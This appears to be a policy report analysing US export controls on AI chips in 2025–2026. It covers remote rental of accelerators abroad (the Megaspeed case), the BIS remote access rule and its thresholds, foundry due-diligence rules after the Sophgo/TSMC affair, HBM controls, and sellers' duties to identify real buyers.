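A Chinese company that rents B300s in Malaysia to train a model only needs to bring back the trained model, which is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China.

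The EAR did not cover remote rental of chips. BIS advised in January 2009 that a company renting out computing power exports nothing to its customer, and it repeated the advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of software that a foreign customer uses on an American server without downloading it. This approach was sensible for web hosting and payroll programs, but with AI accelerators the United States wants to keep the computation itself from Chinese developers, and a customer who rents can get all of it.

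The United States also did not control the finished model in practice, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on model weights. A Chinese company can freely bring a model trained abroad back to China, so US controls have to apply to the chips used to train it.

### Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia

Megaspeed split off from its former Chinese owner in 2023 and rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. The Thai news outlet Thairath names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as a key client. Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix rents data centre space in Malaysia, according to *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, a report by the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV.

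According to trade records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026), a Malaysian sister company of Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment with Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, so the servers bought in the last eight months may have come from earlier orders or other suppliers' stock. Nvidia was not the only seller, and The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced most of the first $2 billion of equipment to the American branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying China's armed forces.

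Investigators want to know whether Megaspeed still has the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg found a gap between the volume of hardware Megaspeed imported and the capacity of its declared data centres. Crypto News Navigator, a much weaker source, puts the imports at 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, more than half of them Blackwells, and reports that Nvidia visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwells. Some of the rest could have been in crates waiting for power, or at sites Nvidia did not visit, but it would be hard to explain the whole gap this way.

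Investigators are also examining whether the data centres gave Chinese companies a way to avoid the export controls, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Renting to Alibaba was not clearly an offence before November 2026 if Megaspeed was an independent Singaporean company that had bought the servers for itself. But its suppliers needed licences if its ultimate parent was Chinese or if it was buying on a Chinese company's behalf. Sources disagree about who ran Megaspeed. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describe Alice Huang as its chief executive in June 2025, but according to a BBC report cited by Hindustan Times, she handed over to a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, in November 2023.

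Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer of chips. In December 2025 it claimed that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and found no evidence of a violation. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry contradicted this on 13 November 2026, announcing that it had never cleared either company. Malaysia lets companies import AI chips without a permit, but since July 2025 it has required one to export high-performance American chips, and the ministry never gave one to Speedmatrix. The lack of a permit doesn't prove that Speedmatrix exported any chips, but any such exports after July 2025 would have been illegal.

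Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A physical count would be better evidence about diversion than invoices, provided that government inspectors can check it. The US authorities had disclosed no charges against the company by 17 November 2026. A week later, The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the authorities had barred the company from buying advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Bain Capital's data-centre business has also removed Megaspeed as a tenant.

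### The data-centre control

The remote access rule, published in the Federal Register as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), puts the licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. The requirement applies to the movement or use of the chips, which lets BIS regulate chip rentals under rules written for goods.

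The control covers advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover HBM sold by itself, which BIS lists alongside the chips but controls separately.

BIS uses the phrase "wherever located", so data centres in Norway are covered as well as those in Malaysia. Data centres in the United States are an exception, because chips installed there have not been exported.

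As in the 2023 rule, the restricted customers are companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a D:5 country. Group D:5 has 22 members, and the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua. The data centre is not allowed to provide the computing "to or for" such a company, so work that someone else does on its behalf can also count.

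**Volume.** The threshold is an aggregate TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres count as linked if a physical or digital network lets them work as a single pool, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data.

A data centre may buy its chips lawfully for German customers and start renting them to a Chinese company a year later. Whoever has the chips must then apply for a licence, even if they played no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

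A foreign product usually falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. Sellers can't use this *de minimis* exception if they know the equipment will serve a restricted use. GPUs make up much of an AI server's value, so the exception would seldom have helped server makers, but it might have helped a company selling a whole prefabricated data centre.

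BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the computing is used for nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that a system that generates new content does not qualify. The same chips can also train language models, so BIS relies heavily on what the customer tells the data centre.

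BIS reviews these licence applications case by case. It presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants to buy a B300, so under the written rules that company has a better chance of renting the chip than of owning it. BIS may also write to a company and require a licence for specified chips if it sees an unacceptable risk that they will end up in a restricted data centre.

**Existing services.** A data centre that was already providing a "significant" volume of computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. It must have the licence by 17 February 2027 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). The text does not define "significant" here, though BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold. Nor, according to WilmerHale, does it identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. This matters because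 an operator that keeps serving an old customer has not shipped anything or changed the use of its chips. The stated penalty is that the operator will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat mainly to those that plan to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips.

### What 12 million TPP looks like

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is about 757.96. A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. The National Law Review gives the same conversion for other hardware:

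| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An installation of 758 H100s is small. At about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, it draws roughly one megawatt. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If all of Megaspeed's reported 136,000 GPUs had been H100s, the total would have been about 180 times the 758-chip threshold.

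A tenant could still train a useful model while staying below the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. With 757 chips, the same training run would take five months. But V3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and a developer also needs computing for experiments, so the threshold would hold back a company that wanted to compete with the leading laboratories.

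The threshold is set in TPP, which measures speed, so it doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 255,500 chip-days and stays below the threshold. A company that rents 1,500 for a week gets 10,500 chip-days, about a twenty-fourth as much, but its host needs a licence.

### Split sites, resellers and American data centres

Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, for a total of 12.7 million. The operator needs a licence only if the sites are linked. This distinction suits training, which needs closely linked chips, but is a poor fit for inference, because a company can answer its users from ten unconnected sites almost as well as from one. Ten sites with 750 H100s each would give the company 7,500 chips without a licence under the new section.

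The rule is less clear when the operator has two Chinese customers at one site, each with 400 H100s. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think it does not settle whether to add the two customers' chips together. BIS's introduction supports both readings, since it refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". Adding them would be the more natural reading of a control on data centres, and a cautious operator will do so until BIS clarifies the point.

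Renting through a reseller makes less difference. If the operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore cloud company that resells the time to a customer in Hangzhou, the customer has indirect access, which BIS expressly covers. The operator needs a licence only if it knows about the customer, but it can't protect itself by not asking who the customer is, because BIS treats a data centre's failure to account for its customers as a red flag.

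The rule also covers some data centres with no Chinese users. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's introduction to the rule extends it to non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company, take part in training them or provide models to the company. It makes sense to cover a Korean contractor that trains a model to order for a Chinese carmaker, since otherwise any Chinese company could hire someone to rent chips for it. The category for providing models is much broader. A French developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway for its own chatbot and sell subscriptions to thousands of clients, including a Chinese retailer. Read literally, BIS's wording could require the Norwegian data centre to get a licence, even though the retailer uses a tiny part of the computing.

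By contrast, a Chinese company can rent 10,000 B200s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule. The National Law Review explains that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, so neither installing the chips in Virginia nor changing their use counts. American agents can inspect a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor, but the Chinese company gets the same computing. The exception applies only to chips in the United States. An American cloud company can install chips in Malaysia without the new country licence, but it needs a licence under section 744.24 if it rents more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies.

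### Did the 2023 rule already forbid it?

A 2023 rule, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, controls chips "for" a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In the introduction to the remote access rule, BIS states that this control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that the company buys or receives. Most sellers had thought it was. BIS gives the example of a Chinese company that remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing, and advises anyone who has broken the requirement to report themselves.

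On this reading, the older section covers some arrangements that the new one allows:

| Arrangement abroad | Older control, as BIS now reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|
| 200 B200s, all rented to one Chinese company (7.2 million TPP) | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 10,000 B200s, 40 percent rented to one Chinese company (144 million TPP) | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| 10,000 B200s, 60 percent rented to one Chinese company (216 million TPP) | Licence needed | Licence needed |

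The older control has no minimum size, so a small operator with a single Chinese tenant can't rely on the new 12 million threshold. A large operator can't rely on a low share of Chinese business either. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator that met this condition would pass the 50 percent test, but a big data centre could still exceed the 12 million threshold many times over.

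BIS can make a reasonable case for its reading. Its 2009 and 2014 advice concerned the rental, whereas the 2023 rule governs the shipment of the chips. If a supplier delivers 5,000 H100s to a data centre built for one Chinese tenant, it is natural to say the chips are for the tenant, whoever signs the purchase order. Before November 2026, the New York Times had also written, in its investigation of Megaspeed, that serving Chinese customers remotely was not necessarily illegal, but could be if a company did it on a Chinese company's behalf.

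Morrison Foerster nevertheless call BIS's statements about past services "contestable", with good reason. The 2023 rule did not mention renting, and BIS had never withdrawn its advice that providing computing power fell outside the EAR. Its May 2026 guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had. The new text further weakens BIS's position by describing the data-centre control as a "logical extension of existing controls", since there was less to extend if the old control already covered renting. Lawyers in private practice had not read the old control that way. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

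The 50 percent threshold is the weakest part of BIS's position. A supplier could perhaps have worked out in 2023 that a data centre built for one Chinese tenant was a problem, but nobody could have derived a threshold of half the total computing power from the word "for". Prosecutors must also prove that a defendant broke the rules wilfully, which would be difficult if the company had relied on BIS's published advice. Civil penalties don't require wilfulness, so suppliers still have to choose between reporting sales they thought were lawful and hoping BIS never asks about them. Megaspeed's suppliers face that choice over billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

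Suppliers cannot easily get a court to rule on the 50 percent test in advance, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from most of the judicial review that ordinarily applies to regulations. A judge may not consider the test until BIS tries to punish someone for failing it.

### Whether to control a service

The argument for the new control is that a ban on selling chips does little if the buyer can rent the same chips abroad. In a letter of 15 November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and blamed the Commerce Department for leaving this option open, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that a Malaysian data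 centre known as A201, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, was expected to serve a large Chinese technology company.

Enforcement should also be easier than it is against smugglers, because a large data centre can't move, its operator usually wants to buy more chips, and American suppliers can ask about its customers before they deliver.

Renting, however, gives the United States leverage that selling does not, because an operator can cut off a tenant within minutes, while a chip in Shenzhen keeps running for years. Banning rentals now would give up the chance to threaten a cut-off later and push Chinese companies towards smuggled or domestic chips that the government can't switch off. This argument is good for inference, which a tenant needs every day, but much weaker for training, because a company keeps the finished model after it loses access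 to the chips.

The control also places heavy duties on companies whose only connection to the United States is the chips they own. A Thai operator must measure how much computing each customer can use, find out who owns the customer and whom it works for, and perhaps rewrite its contracts to get this information. Jones Day see a wider change in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), because the United States now bases licence requirements on services provided with American goods. Cloud companies have spent 17 years building their businesses on the assumption that it would not, and other governments could claim the same power over services that run on their own exports.

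It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export-control law to technology that foreign adversaries use through the cloud, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Congress clearly let BIS control shipments based on their intended use, and the EAR already counted a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. But the requirement that existing services obtain a licence is harder to defend, since it applies even where nobody ships a chip or changes its use.

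The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law by early December 2026. Like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. If the next Congress revives and passes it, BIS could regulate the rental directly. Until then, an operator with an old Chinese customer and no plans to buy more chips has the best legal argument for ignoring the February deadline.

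## Chinese-designed chips made by foreign foundries

Most smuggled and rented accelerators are Nvidia's, but Huawei also got accelerators of its own design from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, years after the United States had cut off its access to them. It appears to have done so through another Chinese company that could still place orders there.

A foundry receives a chip design as a file and prints many copies of it, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The foundry or a separate packaging company then cuts up the wafer and mounts one or more dies on a base, usually adding stacks of HBM for an accelerator. The foundry can do its work without knowing what the finished product will be, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the design.

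### Sophgo's order

The United States has restricted Huawei's supply of chips since 2020, and TSMC stopped serving the company that year. In late 2024, the Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main accelerator, was found to contain dies made by TSMC. They had reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, according to Tweakers' Dutch summary of a Reuters report. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC immediately stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025 in a batch of 16 companies, 14 listed under China and two under Singapore.

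Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government sources, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, put the number at almost three million. The 910B uses one die and the later, more powerful 910C uses two, so the lower estimate is enough for two million 910Bs or one million 910Cs. Some dies fail during packaging, which would reduce both totals.

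Tweakers reports that the Commerce Department was considering fining TSMC a billion dollars or more for this, and that one analyst thought TSMC could be liable because the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei had been too high. The department does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

Sophgo was a Chinese company, so TSMC needed a licence to send it any accelerator die above the US limits, whoever the end user was. Sophgo's name on the order therefore cannot fully explain the shipments. TSMC must also have thought the die was weaker than it was, or failed to find out how powerful it was. Besides better checks on customers' identities, the foundry needed a way to judge a chip without trusting the customer's description of it.

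### Why BIS started counting transistors

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious and investigate it if the chip had more than 50 billion transistors and came with HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later described how customers could get round this test. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the performance limits. A customer can also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Two dies with 45 billion transistors each would both have passed, but together they have 90 billion, more than the 80 billion of an Nvidia H100.

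BIS therefore replaced the test of a chip's speed with two criteria that a foundry can check itself, the manufacturing process it used and the approximate number of transistors in the finished package. This foundry due diligence rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

Under the rule, foundries and packagers must presume that a logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to a memory chip) is a restricted data-centre accelerator if it is made on a "16/14 nanometre" or newer process. The same applies to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. To ship such a chip, the company must either rebut the presumption or get whatever licence an accelerator would need.

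BIS estimates the number of transistors on a die by multiplying its area by the density that the process allows, then adds up all the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a chip reaches 30 billion, the main limit in the rule, at

30,000 million ÷ 91 million ≈ 330 mm²

Standard lithography machines can print a die of up to about 858 square millimetres. A large accelerator die made on this process is therefore well over the limit, while a 100-square-millimetre phone processor, with about 9 billion transistors, is far below it. A 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors per square millimetre, so even the largest printable die holds only about 25 billion. Chips made on that process can exceed the limit only if several dies are combined in one package, which is why BIS also considers who does the packaging.

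### Rebutting the presumption

A foundry could originally rebut the presumption through the identity of the designer or through a transistor count that someone reliable had confirmed.

BIS vetted 33 **approved designers** in advance and named them in the rule, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other companies can apply. A company cannot apply if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, because BIS thinks such a company could come under heavy pressure to mislead foundries.

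An **authorised designer** has not been through that vetting, but it must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on one of two US lists made up mostly of allies (Country Groups A:1 and A:5), have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Until 13 April 2026, meeting these conditions was enough. After that date, under the 2025 text, a company must also have applied for approved status, and its authorisation runs out 180 days after it applies. A start-up that applied on 13 April and heard nothing would have lost its status on 10 October.

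For any other designer, the result depended on who packaged the chip and how many transistors it had. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could do both. For a chip without HBM, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, because BIS expects ordinary chips to gain transistors and even a large chip makes a poor accelerator without fast memory.

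These package tests would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. TSMC would have had to package the dies itself or have an approved company do it, and either company would have noticed a data-centre chip with HBM beside it. A front company in an allied country had an easier route, because until April 2026 it could become an authorised designer by filling in forms, and authorised designers were exempt from the transistor limit.

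BIS relied on reports to catch that kind of customer. Every quarter, a foundry must tell BIS which authorised designers it made presumed or actual accelerators for, with names, addresses, product names and quantities. The first report covered the three months to 30 April 2025. The foundry must also complete a vetting form for each designer, answering questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag, a warning sign that the seller must clear up before it ships.

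BIS made foundries responsible for reporting because only a few in the world can make such chips, while many companies design them. It expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year.

### What changed in November 2026

The 2025 rule let Chinese designers lawfully use TSMC's advanced processes if their chips were small and a trusted company packaged them. The remote access rule ended this option on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review, attestations about the package no longer rebut the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, including Singapore, where the rule also requires licences for shipments. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover much of the former Soviet Union and the Middle East.

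| Way to rebut the presumption | Chinese designer | Singaporean or Israeli designer | Taiwanese or German designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | Not eligible | Possible | Possible |
| Authorised | Not eligible | Not eligible | Possible for 180 days after applying |
| Foundry packages the chip and attests to its size | Closed since 19 November 2026 | Closed since 19 November 2026 | Open |
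| Approved packager attests to its size | Closed since 19 November 2026 | Closed since 19 November 2026 | Open |

BIS also added a licence requirement that depends on who designed the chip. If the chip is an advanced accelerator, or the foundry cannot rebut the presumption that it is, the foundry needs a licence to ship it anywhere for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. A Chinese company cannot avoid this by having TSMC send the chips to a data centre in Norway. BIS said it aimed to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

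TSMC began halting orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers got US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Some Chinese designers had used its 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect. The report says most can now get only the 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging, which places memory and logic close enough together for thousands of connections. A 28-nanometre die holds roughly a sixth as many transistors as a 7-nanometre die of the same size, enough for a capable camera or washing machine chip but not for a competitive accelerator. TSMC said only that it knew about the rule and would comply.

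### Phone chips, Israeli start-ups and Singapore

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments to non-Chinese customers while it reviewed them. A source told Nikkei that the rule affected phone processors and chips for self-driving cars, and that it would hit start-ups in many Asian countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the reports do not give the number of shipments or the length of the delay, so it was unclear in late November how large the disruption was.

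In January 2025, BIS introduced the assumption that every 16-nanometre chip is a controlled one. Tom's Hardware calls this assumption new and attributes the trouble to it, but it caused little trouble for phone chips at first because they easily passed the transistor test. An unapproved designer in Germany or Taiwan can still use that test, but one in Singapore no longer can, even for a television chip with 5 billion transistors.

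Israel has the most to lose among America's partners. It has a large chip-design industry but does not belong to either of the two allied country groups, so its companies cannot become authorised designers. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that BIS has not yet approved. Until BIS approves it, an Israeli start-up that designs an accelerator for German hospitals needs a licence for each transaction, even if no chip goes to China.

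Location and ownership count separately, so foreign ownership doesn't necessarily help. If an unapproved American company puts its chip-design subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary's location alone rules out the package tests. BIS has some reason for this, because a design company needs little more than engineers and software licences, and a Chinese firm can set one up in Singapore much faster than it can build a data centre there. But BIS could have excluded only designers with Chinese parents and let the others use the transistor test, since a television chip designed in Singapore is no more dangerous than one designed in Germany.

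### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Until December 2024, a Chinese designer that had obtained its dies could buy the memory openly. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that US hardware controls had focused on processors until then.

BIS closed this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule requires a licence to send China memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of the stack's footprint. A stack of HBM2E, the generation that Huawei used in the Ascend 910B, moves about 460 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres:

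460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2 gigabytes per second per mm²

That is twice the limit, and every kind of HBM then in production exceeded it. Korean memory falls under the control through a foreign direct product rule, as TSMC's chips do.

Chinese companies had expected this. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, the internet company Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had collected about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

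Those chips would need 3.25 million logic dies, slightly more than the higher estimate of what TSMC made for Sophgo. If both estimates are about right, Huawei had bought roughly matching quantities of foreign dies and foreign memory before the United States cut off each supply. Huawei also gets dies from SMIC, China's largest foundry, and these need the same memory. The HBM would therefore run out before the dies unless a Chinese company learned to make enough of it.

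A stockpile delays the effect of a control and can make the control look useless for a year or two. Huawei could keep increasing its shipments throughout 2025 by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it had stockpiled before the HBM rule cut off its supply. Ascend sales in that period were therefore a poor measure of the rule's effect, because they depended on memory that Samsung had sold in 2024.

### Domestic by design and domestic by manufacture

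The Ascend 910B is a Chinese chip by most accounts, including those of Chinese buyers under pressure to avoid Nvidia. But a 910B with a die from TSMC and memory from Samsung depended on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, as an Nvidia H100 does. An Ascend with a die from SMIC and memory from Samsung is partly made in China. Sales figures grouped by brand do not distinguish between these chips.

The distinction matters for judging US controls because stopping an indirect purchase can either help or hurt domestic chipmakers. Suppose Chinese buyers get 200,000 equally powerful accelerators a year. Smugglers bring in 100,000 from Nvidia, and Chinese designers sell the other 100,000, including 40,000 that a foreign foundry makes from orders placed under a false name. The domestic share is 50 percent.

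| US action | Nvidia chips | Chinese-designed chips | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Seize 40,000 smuggled Nvidia chips | 60,000 | 100,000 | 62.5% |
| Stop the 40,000 foundry orders | 100,000 | 60,000 | 37.5% |

China loses 40,000 accelerators whether a government seizes that many Nvidia chips or stops foundry orders for that many Huawei chips. Seizing the Nvidia chips leaves buyers whom Huawei can serve, while stopping the foundry orders removes the chips Huawei would have sold them. The objection that export controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese companies therefore applies much better to controls on smuggling and renting than to controls on foundry work. The comparison is harder over several years, because designers who lose access to TSMC may bring SMIC the orders and money it needs to improve.

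US controls on how a chip is made can also affect those who buy it later. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced chips designed or produced in China, including the Ascend, "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It advised users to confirm with the supplier that every required authorisation had been in place. The warning is a deterrent outside China. A data-centre operator in Malaysia that buys Ascends could be handling goods that left a foundry illegally, and it has no practical way to find out where each die came from. The United States has little means of enforcing the warning inside China, where Huawei sells most of its accelerators.

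### A Shanghai company's driving chip

Suppose that a Shanghai company designs a processor that runs AI models in self-driving cars, with 20 billion transistors and no HBM. In August 2026 it orders the chip from TSMC in its own name, on the 7-nanometre process. TSMC must presume that the chip is a data-centre accelerator, but it can overcome that presumption by packaging the chip in Taiwan and attesting that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC can then lawfully ship the chip to Shanghai without a licence.

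This is not indirect acquisition, because the real buyer placed the order, the chip was not restricted, and TSMC delivered it to the intended customer. The chip counts as a domestic accelerator under this report's definition because a Chinese company designed it, although every unit came from Taiwan. Growth in the company's sales therefore makes China's domestic chip industry look stronger while increasing its dependence on TSMC.

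On 19 November the same chip becomes restricted, although its design and customer have not changed. The attestation no longer counts, and a Shanghai company can be neither approved nor authorised. It can apply for a licence, redesign the chip for a 28-nanometre process and accept a much slower product, or have SMIC make the chip, if SMIC has the capacity. A chip made by SMIC would be manufactured as well as designed in China.

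A restricted Chinese company could also order chips through a design-service firm in Taiwan. Many legitimate chip companies pay such firms to turn their designs into files that a foundry can use, and the firms often deal with the foundry on the client's behalf. TSMC could receive identical files whether or not the firm discloses whose design it is. If the firm does disclose this, TSMC needs a licence, but if it presents the design as its own, the order is an indirect acquisition like the one Sophgo allegedly arranged.

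## What a seller must know about the real buyer

A design-service firm in Taiwan, a server buyer in Kuala Lumpur and a cloud reseller in Singapore each place orders in their own names. The seller has to work out, often from paperwork alone, whether the named buyer is the real customer or is acting for someone else. US law does not require certainty, but a seller who could have found out and chose not to is nearly as liable as one who knew.

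### Knowledge and red flags

Most licence requirements on indirect routes apply only if the seller has "knowledge". Under the EAR, this means actual knowledge or awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if a seller ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. A distributor who suspects that a Singapore trader is buying for a company in Shenzhen and decides not to ask therefore has knowledge in the legal sense.

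BIS's stock example of a red flag is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The baker may also own an engineering workshop, and the seller can ship once it has evidence of that. If the seller finds no good explanation, it should refuse the order or apply for a licence. If it ships anyway and the lasers reach a prohibited user, BIS can use that as evidence of the seller's knowledge.

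### One buyer under six tests

A seller needs to know where the buyer has its headquarters and who its ultimate parent and beneficial owners are. A company's headquarters is where its managers run it, which may not be where it is registered. Its ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Its beneficial owners are the people who really own or control it, even if the register lists other names.

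A company can be run from one country and owned mostly from another. In an invented example, a cloud company's directors live and work in Singapore. A Shanghai company on the Entity List owns 45 percent of it, a Cayman Islands fund owns another 45 percent, and the managers own the rest. The fund's only investor is a businesswoman in Shenzhen who is on no US list.

| Test | Result | Effect on a sale of B300s in December 2026 |
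|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | Singapore | Licence needed, because the buyer is not American |
| Headquarters | Singapore | Not a Chinese company |
| Ultimate parent | No owner has a majority | Unclear; Chinese if the two large owners act together |
| Entity List | The company is not on it | No match |
| 50 percent affiliates rule | 45 percent listed ownership | Not covered, even if the rule were in force |
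| Beneficial ownership | 90 percent in Chinese hands | No licence requirement by itself, but an obvious red flag |

If the same company bought its chips for a site in Japan, the first row would no longer apply, and the seller would have to rely on the other rows.

BIS's May 2026 guidance told exporters to look past the immediate customer to the end user's parent, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Crowell & Moring also advise sellers to trace beneficial ownership. For AI chips, this mainly helps sellers find the parent, because a chart of registered shareholders would show, for example, a Cayman fund but not who owns it.

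### The customer's customers

Under the remote access rule, a supplier of chips or servers to a foreign data centre must also look at who rents from the data centre. To show that it lacked knowledge, the supplier must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must cover whether a person or company in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer.

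This duty is wider than the licence requirement it supports. Whether a licence is needed depends on the tenant's headquarters or ultimate parent, and on whether the tenant gets more than 12 million TPP of computing, but the seller must also check for Chinese stakes that don't make the holder a parent. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as quoted in the National Law Review. BIS seems to have had in mind companies like Megaspeed, which split off from a Chinese owner in 2023.

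If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the red flag before going ahead. BIS can therefore rely on the missing information instead of having to argue that the warning signs in a particular deal added up to a high probability. The presumption applies equally to a data centre that hides its tenants and one that doesn't know them because it rents through resellers. The second could perhaps save the sale by proving that no reseller can draw more than 12 million TPP, but it would then have to meter every reseller.

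BIS's May 2025 guidance on diversion only advised exporters to check who owned a new customer and whether its data centre could run the chips, especially if the site was above 10 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site holds about 7,700 H100s, or 122 million TPP. A seller who relied mainly on size as a warning sign could have overlooked sites with ten times the computing power that now requires a licence. Ignoring the guidance was not an offence in itself, but BIS could cite an ignored warning sign as evidence of knowledge.

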